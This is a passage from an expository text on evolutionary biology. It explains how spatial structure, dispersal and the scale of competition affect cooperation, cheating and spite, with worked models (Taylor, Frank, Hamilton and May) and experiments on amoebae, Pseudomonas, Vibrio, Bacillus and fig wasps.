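Cells could undo this sorting by moving. Social amoebae crawl in search of bacteria, so it was not obvious that they would form patches. Buttery, Jack and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Structured growth and genetic drift raise relatedness in the social amoeba*. They put about ten million amoebae in the centre of a plate 15 centimetres across. All came from the same wild clone, but some carried a red fluorescent label. The amoebae spread outwards through a lawn of bacteria and later formed fruiting bodies. The researchers counted labelled and unlabelled spores in ten fruiting bodies at each of four distances from the centre.

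Clear zones of one type formed despite the crawling. Relatedness within fruiting bodies was zero at the centre, where the two types were still mixed, and rose to 0.36 at the edge of the plate. It rose because the zones widened towards the edge, while each fruiting body gathered cells from an area of about the same size. When the researchers diluted the nutrients 50-fold, relatedness at the edge reached 0.68, which fits the prediction that scarce food makes lineages separate more.

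By the 1/n formula of the previous section, about three random founders would give a relatedness of 0.36, and one or two would give 0.68, although the colony began with ten million cells. Both values are above 0.25, the level at which Gilbert and colleagues estimated that their *fbxA*⁻ cheater could no longer invade. But both are well below the 0.975 that the same researchers measured in wild fruiting bodies, so drift at the edge probably explains only part of the high relatedness in nature.

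Buttery and colleagues also saw a mutant arise on a plate that started with a single clone. The mutant couldn't make normal fruiting bodies, and its descendants filled a sector of their own, so most of them had other mutants for neighbours and few cooperators to exploit. But the sector was unusually wide, which suggests that the mutant also grew faster than its ancestor. Patches do not hold back such a strain, as Inglis and colleagues found with their fast-growing cheater.

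### How far the public good travels

Living in a patch of cooperators gives little protection if the public good drifts out of the patch. We can work out how much protection remains in a simple case. Picture a surface divided into parallel strips of width w, each filled at random with either cooperators or cheaters. The public good spreads sideways from its producer and becomes scarcer with distance, falling to about 37% over each length λ (the Greek letter lambda). Averaged over all the producers in a strip, the share of the good that stays in the strip is

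s = 1 − (λ/w)(1 − e^(−w/λ))

The rest goes to other strips, where the recipients are cooperators with probability p, the cooperators' share of the whole population. Cooperators therefore make up a share q = s + (1 − s)p of all recipients. Putting this into the earlier formula for relatedness gives

r = s

Relatedness among those who receive the good is thus the share of the good that stays in the producer's own patch.

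| Patch width divided by the good's reach (w/λ) | Relatedness (r) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

In a population with 5% cheaters, the hypothetical siderophore producers from the earlier sections break even at a relatedness of about 0.21, which they reach when the patches are about half as wide as λ. This calculation considers only who receives the good, and ignores whether the cells have room for their extra offspring.

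Nadell, Foster and Xavier also simulated an enzyme that diffuses. Secreting it slowed the cooperators' growth, but the enzyme sped up the growth of any cell once enough had accumulated around it. The researchers based the sizes of both effects on measurements of elastase, a digestive enzyme of *P. aeruginosa*. They started with equal numbers of cooperators and cheaters and let the biofilm grow to a height of a tenth of a millimetre. With a thick growing layer (δ = 10), the cheaters always won. At δ = 2, cooperators won only within a narrow range of enzyme production, because making more enzyme also slowed their growth more. At δ = 1, when the lineages grew into separate towers, cooperators won over a much wider range.

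They then considered a population of many such biofilms. Even when the growing layer was thick and cooperators lost to cheaters inside each mixed biofilm, rare cooperators could often invade a population of cheaters. This was because biofilms with cooperators grew more, as in the pooled cultures of Chuang and colleagues. But cheaters could also invade a population of cooperators, and cooperators could eliminate them only when the growing layer was thin.

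Nadell and colleagues review laboratory evidence that the distance siderophores travel affects how well cheaters do. *P. aeruginosa* cells that make siderophores do better against non-producers on stiffer agar, where siderophores diffuse more slowly. On glass, cells pass siderophores only to their immediate neighbours, which are mostly clone-mates, so cheaters get almost nothing.

But growth in a biofilm does not always stop cheating, even in the same species. Popat, Crusz and colleagues (2012), in *Quorum-sensing and cheating in bacterial biofilms*, studied *P. aeruginosa* mutants that don't take part in quorum sensing, a system in which cells release signal molecules and adjust their behaviour to the amount around them. Quorum sensing controls the production of several public goods. The mutants exploited these goods inside biofilms, made the biofilms thinner and less dense, and reduced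 growth more in biofilms than in liquid. These results may differ from the siderophore results because some of these goods travel further than a siderophore passed between touching cells.

### Cholera bacteria that digest chitin

In *Solutions to the Public Goods Dilemma in Bacterial Biofilms* (2014), Drescher, Nadell and colleagues directly tested whether producers benefit from keeping a public good close. They used *Vibrio cholerae*, the cholera bacterium, which in the sea lives on chitin, the tough material in crab shells and insect skeletons. The cells can't absorb chitin whole, so they secrete enzymes called chitinases, which break it into small sugars that any nearby cell can absorb. The team made a cheater by deleting the two main chitinase genes.

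In shaken flasks with flakes of chitin, cheaters grew about 4% faster than producers when producers made up more than a fifth of the starting mixture. When producers were rarer, they gained slightly on cheaters, perhaps because the sugar was too scarce for shaking to spread it evenly.

The researchers then left the flasks unshaken, which should have let the strains separate. Producers now gained when they were rare but still lost when they were common. The team also reduced the starting density to a thousandth of that in the sea, so that the cells were about a third of a millimetre apart on average, but cheaters still exploited the producers. They did so even when neither strain could swim. The sugar spread evenly through the chamber in less than 5 hours, while the competition lasted 180, so growing in separate patches could not keep it from the cheaters.

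Two changes gave producers the advantage at every starting proportion. The first was a mutation that makes cells secrete more matrix and form thick biofilms. The team gave it to both strains, so they still differed only in chitinase production. In a thick biofilm, cells absorb most of the sugar before it escapes. A model based on the team's measurements predicted that a biofilm five cells thick would lose 100,000 times less sugar than a single layer, or about 18 times less with each added layer. Each layer absorbs most of the sugar that reaches it because the sugar is too dilute to saturate the cells' uptake. The extra matrix also kept the two strains further apart, so the mutation improved both patch width and reach.

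The second change was to let water flow over the chitin. The team tried speeds from 13 to 2,100 micrometres per second. Even the slowest matches the sinking speed of a chitin grain only about 4 micrometres in radius, and most drifting particles in the sea are larger and sink faster. Flow carries the escaped sugar away before distant cells can use it. All cells end up with less, but cheaters lose more because they have no chitinases working right beside them. Whether flow or diffusion dominates depends on the Péclet number,

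Pe = Ua / D

where U is the flow speed, a is the size of a chitin flake, and D is how fast the sugar diffuses. At the highest speed it was 590, so flow was by far the faster way for sugar to leave.

All sequenced wild strains of *V. cholerae* carry several chitinase genes, which would be surprising if cheaters usually won in the sea. Only some wild strains form thick biofilms, so Drescher and colleagues suspected that flow also plays a part in nature. They also suggest, but did not test, that thick biofilms protect producers in other species, such as the slimy strains of *P. aeruginosa* that dominate most infected cystic fibrosis lungs. The more recent *Cooperative environmental engineering via biofilm formation can stabilize consumer-resource systems* likewise describes the matrix as partly privatising public goods, and argues that this can stabilise cooperative populations even with cheaters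 present.

Sorting into wide patches favours some kinds of cooperation, but it separates strains or species that each need something the other makes. Nadell and colleagues report in their review that such partnerships need some mixing, but that too much mixing exposes them to cheaters.

### Slime that smothers the neighbours

Secreting matrix can give a cell's lineage an advantage over its neighbours, even though the matrix looks like a public good because it holds the whole biofilm together. Foster and Xavier (2007) found this in a simulation in *Cooperation and conflict in microbial biofilms*. The matrix takes up room, so it pushes the cell's later descendants up and out to where there is more oxygen. Neighbouring lineages that make no matrix end up underneath and suffocate. Foster and Xavier compare this to plants growing tall to reach the light.

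If slime works this way, a cell that stops making it gains nothing and gets buried. Mixing strains should then favour slime producers, whereas it favours cheaters when the product is a shared enzyme. Real bacteria do use their matrix this way. According to the same review, both *V. cholerae* and *P. fluorescens* gain a better position by producing it, because it displaces their competitors or cuts them off from nutrients.

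In the floating mats that Brockhurst studied, however, cells that made no polymer did spread, because the polymer holds up the whole mat, including the non-producers. The same kind of product can be a shared good in one setting and a weapon in another, so researchers have to establish by experiment which it is before they call the non-producers cheaters.

Non-producers can also spread within biofilms by evolving a way to interfere with their competitors, as Martin and colleagues reported in 2017. Exploiting the public good is then only part of the reason they gain.

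### What happens where patches meet

Cheaters can still exploit cooperators at the borders between their patches. Some of these borders form between strains that don't mix. *Nonkin interactions between Bacillus subtilis soil isolates* (Belcijan Pandur, Kraigher and colleagues, 2024) examined swarming, in which bacteria move together across a surface. Swarming *B. subtilis* cells secrete surfactin, a soap-like molecule that helps all nearby cells slide. When the team mixed producers and non-producers in equal numbers and repeatedly moved cells from the swarm's edge to a fresh plate, swarming soon collapsed. Six populations that started with only producers were still swarming after 20 transfers.

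Swarms of very closely related *B. subtilis* strains merge when they meet, while less related ones form a visible line between them. Researchers let a mixed swarm of producers and non-producers grow towards another strain about 3 centimetres away. Non-producers had less of an advantage when facing a strain that formed a line than when facing one that merged. The researchers then let 12 to 14 populations of producers evolve opposite each strain for 20 rounds. Populations that met the less related strain were less likely to end up containing cells that swarmed badly. The researchers sampled only the area where the swarms met, so they did not measure how cheaters fared in the rest of the swarm.

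In *Spatial Structure Facilitates Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Hol, Galajda and colleagues (2013) compared shaken flasks with a habitat where cells could settle in patches. The cooperators were normal *E. coli* cells, which stop multiplying when food runs low and use what is left to stay alive. The cheaters had a weakened version of the gene that controls this switch, so they kept growing. Cultures with many cheaters became denser than normal on the first day, but many of their cells had died by the fourth.

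The researchers started the flask cultures with cheaters at five proportions between 10% and 90%, and followed them for eight days. During the first day, the cheaters' share fell unless they were already in the majority. But once food became scarce, their share began to rise, and from the fifth day it rose in every culture.

For the structured habitat, they built 85 chambers, each a tenth of a millimetre across, joined by narrow corridors. The cells could swim between chambers or settle and grow in clusters. The experiments began with equal numbers of each type. The proportions varied widely between chambers and kept changing, but cheaters stayed at around half of the population across the whole habitat. Structure kept the cooperators from dying out, but they did not displace the cheaters. In Drescher and colleagues' unshaken flasks, producers gained when rare and lost when common, which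 also suggests coexistence.

Borenstein, Meir and colleagues (2013), in *Non-Local Interaction via Diffusible Resource Prevents Coexistence of Cooperators and Cheaters*, reached a different result in a computer model. They filled every site of a square grid with either a producer or a non-producer of a public good. When a cell divided, its daughter replaced one of the four cells next to it. Earlier models of this kind, in which cells affected only the neighbours they competed with, often allowed both types to persist. When Borenstein and colleagues let the public good diffuse further, one type eventually took over. Non-producers had the advantage if the good's benefit was below a critical value, and producers had it above that value.

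Producers need such a large benefit because the good diffuses, so a producer at the border receives only a little more than the non-producer beside it. For a straight border between the two types, the calculated difference is about 24% of what a cell receives deep inside the producers' territory if λ is two cell widths, and only 5% if λ is ten. In the second case, producers advance only if the benefit deep inside their territory is more than about 20 times the cost of production.

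The model leaves out conditions that may have helped both types persist in the experiments. Hol and colleagues' bacteria could swim to another chamber, and their food supply changed over time. The model's cells stay fixed on a grid and have no empty space to grow into.

The lack of space also explains why producers do much worse on the grid than in the calculation with strips. With λ at ten cell widths and patches a hundred cells wide, 90% of the good stays in the patch where it was made, so relatedness is 0.9. By Hamilton's rule, production should then be favored even if the benefit is only slightly larger than the cost. But most of the good goes to producers in the interior of the patch, where every neighboring site is already occupied by another producer. Although they divide faster, their daughters can only replace relatives.

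## Why can competition among relatives cancel the benefit of living among them?

In the first section's example, pooling all the cells raised the cooperators' share from 50% to 72.4%, because group A, where they were common, had grown to 820 cells and group B to only 196. Now suppose that each group can send only 100 cells into the next round, however large it has grown, so cells compete for places with others in their own group. Cooperators make up 87.8% of the cells from group A and 8.2% of those from group B, so their overall share falls from 50% to 48%.

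Relatedness is 0.64 in both cases, and the cooperators give the same help at the same cost. They lose in the second case because each cell competes for a place only with other members of its group. Group A grew large because of the help, but it gets no extra places, and cheaters still outgrow cooperators within each group. Limited dispersal can create the same situation across a whole population, because the extra offspring stay near where they were born.

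### Helping the neighbours on a crowded patch

Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, worked out mathematically how closely the two effects balance in a population divided into patches. The problem came from the biologist David Wilson, who with his colleagues had run a computer simulation in which breeding females on a grid could help their neighbours, and their offspring settled nearby. Neighbours became close relatives, as expected. But altruism spread only if the altruist herself gained more from it than she lost, as in a well-mixed population. Changing the dispersal rate didn't alter this condition. Patches of altruists couldn't export their extra offspring, and selfish types easily invaded from nearby.

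Taylor replaced the grid with infinitely many patches, each with room for N breeding females. In the simplest version, the females reproduce asexually, so every offspring is a genetic copy of its mother. At the start of each generation, the females on a patch may help each other. A female who helps loses c offspring and adds b offspring to the patch's total. All N females, including the helper, share this benefit equally, so she gets b/N offspring back.

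Each female then has many offspring and dies. Each offspring stays on its home patch with probability s, or leaves for a patch so far away that it has no relatives there. Finally, natives and immigrants compete for the N breeding places on each patch. N is the same however many offspring the patch has produced.

To find out whether helping spreads, Taylor counted every offspring that an act of help adds or removes, and weighted each by its relatedness to the helper:

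W = −c + bR − s²(b − c)R

Helping spreads if W is positive. R is the relatedness between a female and an average offspring born on her patch, her own included.

The first term is the helper's loss of c offspring, each of which counts in full because it would have been a copy of her. The second term is the gain from the b extra offspring, whose average relatedness to her is R. These two terms alone would give Hamilton's rule.

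The third term accounts for competition. Each act of help adds a net b − c offspring to the patch. A fraction s of them stay, and since the number of places is fixed, they displace an equal number of competitors. A displaced competitor was born on the same patch with probability s, in which case its average relatedness to the helper is R. Otherwise it was an unrelated immigrant, and its loss doesn't count against the helper. Multiplying the fraction that stay by the probability that a displaced competitor was born on the patch gives s². Extra offspring that leave displace only competitors unrelated to the helper.

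R itself depends on how many offspring stay:

R = 1/N + ((N − 1)/N)s²R

To see why, pick two offspring born on the same patch. With probability 1/N they have the same mother and are identical. Otherwise they have different mothers, who were both born on the patch with probability s². In that case the mothers' relatedness is also R, because R has settled at a value that stays the same from one generation to the next. If either mother came from elsewhere, the offspring are unrelated. Solving for R gives

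R = 1 / (N − (N − 1)s²)

If nobody stays, R reduces to 1/N, the relatedness in a group with N random founders. If almost everybody stays, R approaches 1.

### The threshold that dispersal cannot move

The recursion also implies that 1 − s²R equals NR(1 − s²). Putting this into the equation for W leaves

W = R(1 − s²)(b − Nc)

As long as some offspring leave, R and 1 − s² are both positive, so the sign of W depends only on the last bracket. Helping spreads when b is greater than Nc, or

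b/N > c

The left side is the part of the benefit that returns to the helper. She should therefore help only if that part makes up for what she loses by helping, just as if all her neighbours were unrelated to her.

With four breeders on each patch, the results are:

| Share of offspring that stay (s) | Relatedness (R) | b/c needed by Hamilton's rule without competition (1/R) | b/c actually needed |
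|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 3.25 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 1.57 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 4 |

Suppose an act takes one offspring from the helper and adds two to the patch, on patches where 90% stay. The loss counts as 1 and the gain as 2 × 0.64, or 1.27 with R unrounded, so without competition the helper would have a net gain of 0.27. But the patch now has one more offspring, and the expected loss to the helper's relatives from competing with it is 0.81 × 0.64, or about 0.52. Subtracting this loss makes W −0.24. For W to reach zero, the act would have to produce four offspring. The gain would then be 2.55 and the loss from competition 1.55, and the difference would equal the one offspring that the helper gave up.

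If only half the offspring stay, the competition term for the same act falls from 0.52 to 0.08. But relatedness falls too, so the gain from the two extra offspring is now only 0.62, which is less than the helper's loss.

Dispersal does affect how fast selection works. The factor R(1 − s²) is 0.25 when everyone leaves and 0.12 when 90% stay. When selection acts against altruists, it is therefore about half as strong in the more viscous population, so they still disappear, but more slowly. If nobody ever left, W would be zero, because chance would eventually turn each patch into a single clone, leaving no differences for selection to act on.

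### What the proof depends on

Sexual reproduction doesn't change the result. Taylor found the same threshold, b/N > c, when he repeated the count for species with two copies of each gene and for species such as wasps, whose males have only one. He also reported, more generally, that in any uniform population with partial dispersal between sites, the effects of help on neighbours cancel and only the helper's direct gain or loss remains. The field of plants from the first section is an example.

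The proof needs several other assumptions. The number of places per patch is fixed, so a productive patch can't expand. Generations don't overlap, so a helper never competes with her own offspring. Adults help each other after settling, when only their offspring have yet to disperse. Taylor pointed out that help given just before dispersal can be altruistic and still spread. Selection is also weak, meaning that b and c are small compared with a female's total output, so R can be calculated as if the helping gene had no effect.

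Whitlock and Van Dyken (2011) found in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited* that exact cancellation also requires a patch's effective size to equal its actual number of breeders. Effective size is the number of equally successful breeders that would produce the relatedness found in the patch. It is often smaller than the actual number, for instance when a few breeders produce most of the offspring. True altruism can then evolve, and does so more easily in more viscous populations.

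Even where the proof holds, some theorists dispute whether it rules out altruism. Taylor measured costs and benefits in offspring before they compete for places, but some theorists prefer to count adult offspring, as Hamilton did. Suppose a female gives up one offspring to produce five on a patch of four breeders, where 90% of offspring stay. Her share of the benefit is 1.25, so she is 0.25 ahead before competition. But the four extra offspring on the patch take the equivalent of 0.81 places from her own offspring, leaving her 0.56 behind. The behaviour still spreads because her share of the benefit, b/N, is greater than the cost, c, so it is altruism when measured in adult offspring. The threshold for it to spread is the same under both definitions.

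Networks don't always produce the same cancellation. Grafen and Archetti (2008) explain the difference by how far from the helper the extra competition reaches.

### Relatedness compared with whom?

Hamilton's rule appears to fail in Taylor's population, because relatedness is high but altruism doesn't spread. One solution, from 1994, keeps the condition rb > c but measures relatedness differently. In the earlier formula, r = (q − p) / (1 − p), q is the share of cooperators among those who receive help, and p is the share of cooperators in the whole population. The 1994 version redefines p as the share of cooperators among the recipients' competitors.

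In the opening example, where each group sends out 100 cells, the cells that receive help compete only with each other, so q equals p, r is zero, and helping is a pure loss. When all the cells go into one pool, they compete with the whole population, and r is 0.64 again.

The same repair works for Taylor's patches. There, the recipients' relatedness to the helper is R, and that of the individuals they displace is s²R on average. Relatedness compared with these competitors is therefore

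(R − s²R) / (1 − s²R)

which always comes to 1/N. On a patch of four it is 0.25 whether 50% or 90% of the offspring stay. The helper is one of the four recipients, and her relatedness to herself is 1, so the other three must average zero. They are close relatives compared with the population at large, but no closer than the individuals whose places their offspring take.

Comparing neighbours' genes with those of the whole population overestimates the benefit of helping if the neighbours' offspring also compete with each other. A biologist who uses this comparison to test the theory in the field may find high relatedness and expect too much helping.

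### The scale of competition

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank left relatedness as it was and instead added a number for the scale of competition, a. This is the share of competition that takes place within the local group, from 0 if it is all global to 1 if it is all local. Helping is favoured if

r[b − a(b − c)] > c

If a helper gives up c offspring so that others in its group can have b more, the group gains b − c offspring and itself bears a fraction a of the extra competition. Selection then favors helping when rb − c − ar(b − c) > 0, where r is relatedness within the group. If a is 0, this is Hamilton's rule, rb > c. If a is 1, it reduces to rc > c, which is impossible because r can't be above 1.

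If help gives the recipient five times what the helper loses, selection favors it only when relatedness (r) is above 0.2 under global competition, 0.33 when half the competition is local, and 0.71 when nine tenths of it is. A larger benefit can make up for a good deal of local competition, but no benefit is large enough when competition is completely local.

Taylor's equation has the same form, with s² in place of a. On his patches, a is therefore 0.25 if half the offspring stay and 0.81 if 90% do. When more offspring stay, both relatedness and the scale of competition rise, so neither can be studied alone in such a population.

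Frank's framework also predicts how much individuals should cooperate when they can cooperate to any degree. Frank (2024), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, describes patches that contain two kinds of individual. Rapacious ones take resources quickly and wastefully, and outcompete their neighbours. Prudent ones take less, so a patch full of them exports more offspring. Biologists call the resulting overuse of shared resources a tragedy of the commons. In the basic model, an individual's fitness is

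w = (x/y)(1 − y)

where x is how hard the individual competes and y is the average for its group. The first factor is the individual's share of what the group produces, and the second is the group's output. Selection leads to a level of competitiveness of 1 − r, where no small change in either direction pays. The rest, r, is the level of cooperation, so unrelated individuals don't cooperate at all and members of a clone cooperate fully.

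This version assumes that productive groups can send out all their extra offspring. To include local limits, we can divide fitness by the competition that the offspring face, a fraction a of which comes from the group itself. The stable level of cooperation then becomes

r(1 − a) / (1 − ar)

When relatedness (r) is 0.75, the level of cooperation is 0.75 if all competition is global, 0.6 if half of it is local, and zero if all of it is local. When r is 0.25, the corresponding levels are 0.25, 0.14 and zero. The gap between the two cases falls from 0.5 when all competition is global (a = 0) to 0.2 when 90% of it is local (a = 0.9), so relatedness makes less difference as competition becomes more local.

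Frank's 2024 article also has a model with a parameter called a, but that parameter measures only how locally individuals compete for their shares, and it has the opposite effect. The output of groups always competes globally. With r = 0.75, cooperation in that model rises from 0.43 when individuals compete globally to 0.75 when they compete locally, because they gain little by competing harder against neighbours who do the same. Local competition therefore undermines cooperation only if it limits how much a productive group can export. Frank notes that if local resources fix a group's output regardless of how its members behave, competitiveness tends to increase whatever their relatedness.

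### Twelve tubes, pooled or kept equal

To test these predictions, researchers have to vary relatedness and the scale of competition separately, which is hard in nature because limited dispersal both raises relatedness and makes competition more local. In 2004, a team from Edinburgh and Bath did this with *P. aeruginosa*, using a strain that makes the siderophore pyoverdine and a mutant that doesn't. Producers form green colonies and mutants form white ones, so both are easy to count. The team first confirmed that pyoverdine was a public good in their cultures by growing the strains apart and together.

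Each population in the main experiment had 12 tubes and started with equal numbers of the two strains. For high relatedness, each tube received a single clone, so half the tubes started with only producers and half with only cheaters. For low relatedness, each tube received two clones, one of each type in the first round. The 1/n formula gives a relatedness of 1 for one clone and 0.5 for two clones picked at random.

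After 24 hours of growth, the researchers set the scale of competition by how they chose the founders of the next round. In half the populations, they mixed equal volumes from all 12 tubes and picked colonies at random. Tubes with denser growth supplied more founders, so competition between tubes was important. In the other half, every tube supplied the same number of colonies regardless of how densely it had grown, so bacteria competed mainly with others in their own tube.

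The invented growth rates from the earlier sections show what to expect. The table gives the cooperators' share after one round if they start at 50% and the two clones in a tube are picked at random:

| | Tubes pooled | Equal contributions |
|---|---|---|
| One clone per tube | 90% | 50% |
| Two clones per tube | 66% | 47% |

Relatedness makes a difference of 24 percentage points when the tubes are pooled, but only 3 when they contribute equally.

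The researchers ran four populations under each of the four combinations for six transfers, or about 42 bacterial generations. Cooperators did better at high relatedness (F = 73.6, P < 0.0001) and when the tubes were pooled (F = 44.8, P < 0.0001). F compares the variation a treatment explains with the variation left over, so both effects were large. Relatedness also mattered less when the tubes contributed equally (F = 7.4, P = 0.019), as the theory predicts. Together, relatedness, the scale of competition and their interaction explained 94% of the variation in the cooperators' share.

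Cooperators increased significantly in one of the four combinations, cheaters increased in two, and the proportions didn't change significantly in the fourth. The fourth was presumably the one with single clones and equal contributions, where the proportions could hardly change because each tube contained only one type and supplied the same number of colonies as every other tube. We can learn little about bacteria from that result, because it follows from the design. The tubes with two clones are more informative, because producers and cheaters competed in them. Pooling helped producers in that case because some tubes received two producer clones by chance, grew densely and supplied more of the founders.

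Infections probably lie between these extremes. Bacteria compete locally while they grow inside a patient, but more globally when they spread to new ones. The researchers suggested that the scale of competition could affect how harmful a pathogen becomes, because siderophores help bacteria grow in the body and damage it. If a disease-control programme reduced transmission and made competition more local without changing relatedness, it might select for bacteria that make fewer siderophores and do less harm. The experiment included no infected animals or patients, so this remains a hypothesis.

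### Brothers that fight inside figs

In *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives*, West, Pen and Griffin use fig wasps as an extreme example of competition between relatives cancelling selection for altruism. In many species, the males are wingless and mate inside the fig where they developed, before the winged females leave. Males of some species have armoured bodies and huge jaws, which they use to tear off each other's legs and heads, while males of other species don't fight.

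Hamilton had suggested that males should fight less in species where the males in a fig are more closely related. If only one female lays her eggs in a fig, all the males in it are brothers. But they compete for mates only within the fig, so a is 1. If a male spares his brother, any matings the brother gains come at the expense of other males in the fig, who are on average just as closely related, so relatedness should make no difference to how much males fight. They should fight more when there are fewer females to mate with, because each mating is worth more.

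In 2001, researchers tested this with 25 species of wasp from Malaysian figs. They kept ripe figs in jars until the wasps came out, and scored each male's injuries, from 0.5 points for a lost antenna to a maximum of 8 for wounds such as a severed head. The average score for a species ranged from 0.05 to 5.5, and in one species almost half the males had severe injuries. The number of females per fig ranged from about two to more than 500.

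Closely related species tend to fight to a similar degree because they have a common ancestor. The researchers therefore compared branches of the wasps' family tree instead of treating the 25 species as independent, which left 16 comparisons. Relatedness explained 6% of the variation in injuries, which could easily be chance (P = 0.33). The number of females explained 28% (P = 0.03), and males had fewer injuries in species with more females per fig. However, the share of males with severe injuries was significantly related to the number of females only when the researchers left out comparisons among the species that pollinate figs.

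With so few comparisons, the study could have missed a modest effect of relatedness. The researchers also inferred relatedness from the proportion of males instead of measuring it from the wasps' genes. Mothers produce a higher proportion of daughters when fewer mothers share a fig, so the sex ratio indirectly indicates how many families are present.

In *Fighting in fig wasps*, Cook, Reuter and colleagues raise two other factors that could affect whether brothers kill each other. Brothers may never develop in the same fig, or males may not be able to recognise them. Poor recognition is less of a problem for the comparison between species, since selection could make all the males of a species less aggressive if their rivals were usually brothers. If brothers rarely met, the problem would be bigger, because there would be little competition between relatives to explain. But later work on pollinating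 fig wasps, whose males biologists had long assumed don't fight, found that fighting between brothers had evolved at least four times.

The 2001 team suspected that local competition might also explain why relatedness fails to predict helping in some other animals, such as meerkats that watch for predators. But in each case the helpers might benefit directly from helping, so the pattern alone doesn't show that competition is responsible.

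### When harming neighbours pays

Completely local competition removes the advantage of helping neighbours and can make harming them worthwhile. Biologists use the term spite for behaviour that harms both the actor and the recipient. Gardner and West argue in *Spite and the scale of competition* that local competition favours spite.

Suppose half the cells in a group of 100 make a toxin they are immune to. Making it kills 5 of the 50 toxin makers, and the toxin kills 25 of the 50 others. The group shrinks to 70 cells, but the toxin makers' share rises from 50% to 64%. If every group sends 100 cells into the next round, the toxin makers gain 14 places. If groups instead contribute in proportion to their size, the toxin makers lose 5 cells, and most of the benefit of the killing goes to cells in other groups. Cooperation has the opposite effect, making the group larger but lowering the cooperators'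 share of it.

Relatedness also has to be intermediate. In a group of only toxin makers, there are no rivals to kill, but making the toxin still reduces each one's fitness. If a group has very few toxin makers, they may produce too little toxin to kill many rivals, and most of the space that opens up goes to others.

Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa* using bacteriocins, toxins that bacteria use against competing strains. The spiteful, toxin-producing bacteria did better when competition was local rather than global, and at intermediate rather than high relatedness, as the theory predicts. The same conditions work against cooperators that help their neighbours indiscriminately.

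Local competition can therefore favour both siderophore cheating and attacking with toxins under the same conditions. Inglis, Brown and Buckling make this point in *Spite Versus Cheats*, noting that *P. aeruginosa* often makes toxins and siderophores simultaneously. A decline in siderophore production doesn't necessarily mean that the bacteria have become harmless to each other.

The argument also extends to partners who aren't related. In *Cooperation and the scale of competition in humans*, West, Gardner and colleagues apply it to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player scores three points if both cooperate and one if both defect, while a lone defector scores five and the partner zero. In a large population, pairs who keep cooperating outscore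 pairs who keep defecting. But if the two players compete only with each other for a single prize, only the difference between their scores matters, so three points each is no better than one each. West and colleagues therefore argue that local competition is a problem for explanations of human cooperation based on reciprocity or punishment, as well as for those based on kinship.

### Leaving home to avoid relatives

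Competition among relatives can also favour individuals that leave home, even when the journey will probably kill them. Frank explains that offspring that stay succeed partly by outcompeting related neighbours, whereas those that leave compete with strangers.

Hamilton and the ecologist Robert May worked out an extreme case in 1977. Each patch has room for one adult, which reproduces without sex and then dies. If a fraction m of the offspring that leave die on the way, the stable proportion that should leave is

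d = 1 / (1 + m)

A parent should send away 53% of its offspring even if 90% of those that leave die. The home patch has only one place, and one of the parent's own offspring will probably win it however many stay, so an additional offspring at home mostly competes with its siblings. If it leaves, it has a small chance of reaching another patch and taking the place there from a stranger.

Less closely related competitors provide less reason to leave. When relatedness among the offspring on a patch is r, the stable proportion is

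d = (r − m) / (r − m²)

as long as m is below r, and nobody should leave if it is above. If 30% of travellers die, 77% of offspring should leave when r is 1, but only 49% when r is 0.5. Leaving also brings strangers together, which lowers relatedness on the patches and with it the advantage of leaving. In patches with several breeding places, the proportion that leaves therefore settles at a level that depends on both the number of places and the danger of the journey.

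## When does limited dispersal favour cooperation after all?

Limited dispersal has no effect on cooperation in Taylor's model because it raises relatedness and local competition together. Anything that changes one more than the other can break this balance. Jacob (2016) lists candidates from theoretical work, including overlapping generations, empty patches, expansion into new territory and dispersal in groups.

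To compare them, we can rearrange Frank's condition from the previous section to give the benefit an act must produce for each unit of cost:

b/c > (1 − aR) / (R(1 − a))

R is relatedness and a is the scale of competition. In Taylor's model, with four breeders per patch and 90% of offspring staying, R is 0.64, a is 0.81 and the threshold benefit-to-cost ratio for cooperation is 4. This threshold falls if R rises while a stays the same, or if a falls while R stays the same.

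### Help given before the young leave

Adults in Taylor's model help each other after they have settled. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* (Kanwal and Gardner, 2022) models offspring that help each other on their home patch before any of them leaves. When all offspring leave with the same fixed probability, the threshold for helping to spread is the same as Taylor's. With four breeders on a patch, the benefit must be more than four times the cost, however many offspring leave and however dangerous the journey.

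However, the benefit goes to different individuals. In Taylor's model, an adult helper on a patch of four gets a quarter of the benefit back herself. An offspring that helps gets almost nothing back because she is one of a large brood, but a quarter of the benefit goes to her sisters, who are genetic copies of her. If she gives up one unit of survival and the others on the patch gain five, helping spreads even though she is worse off.

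Platt and Bever are more optimistic about this timing in *Kin competition and the evolution of cooperation*. They argue that young animals that help each other before separating have close relatives to help and fewer chances to compete with them. This is true compared with adults that help after scattering, whose new neighbours may all be strangers. But Platt and Bever add that relatives can still compete if breeding sites are scarce, as they are on Kanwal and Gardner's full patches. Helping early therefore makes altruism possible there, but limited dispersal still doesn't make it easier.

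The most extreme altruists are sterile workers, such as those of many ants. In *Population viscosity can promote the evolution of altruistic sterile helpers and eusociality*, Lehmann et al. (2008) found that limited dispersal can select for a sterile worker caste even under the simplest assumptions about the life cycle. They were responding to a widespread view that altruism needs special conditions.

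The threshold of four shows how this can happen. Suppose one of a mother's daughters becomes a worker and raises the output of a four-mother patch by five daughters. The mother loses one fertile daughter but gains 1.25 as her share of the five, so a gene that makes some daughters sterile can spread even though the worker herself has no offspring.

The disagreement with Taylor is therefore partly about definitions. Theorists may classify an act as altruism if they count adult offspring but not if they count newborns, and the act spreads under the same conditions either way.

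### Making room for the extra offspring

The cancellation also depends on each patch having a fixed number of places. Platt and Bever call a population elastic if a group can increase what it contributes to the next generation, for instance by growing denser, spreading over more ground or sending out more migrants. Siblings in a womb are at the opposite extreme, because they share what their mother provides and can't increase it by helping each other.

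Male fig wasps also compete for a fixed number of females, but male wild turkeys can increase the number available to them. Related male turkeys court in coalitions, and Platt and Bever report that these coalitions do better overall than males courting alone. The subordinate males do worse than they would alone, but their relatives gain enough to make up for it.

Platt and Bever add the effect of group size to Hamilton's rule. With the cost c written as a positive number, helping spreads if

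br + d(eᵢ + r·e_g) > c

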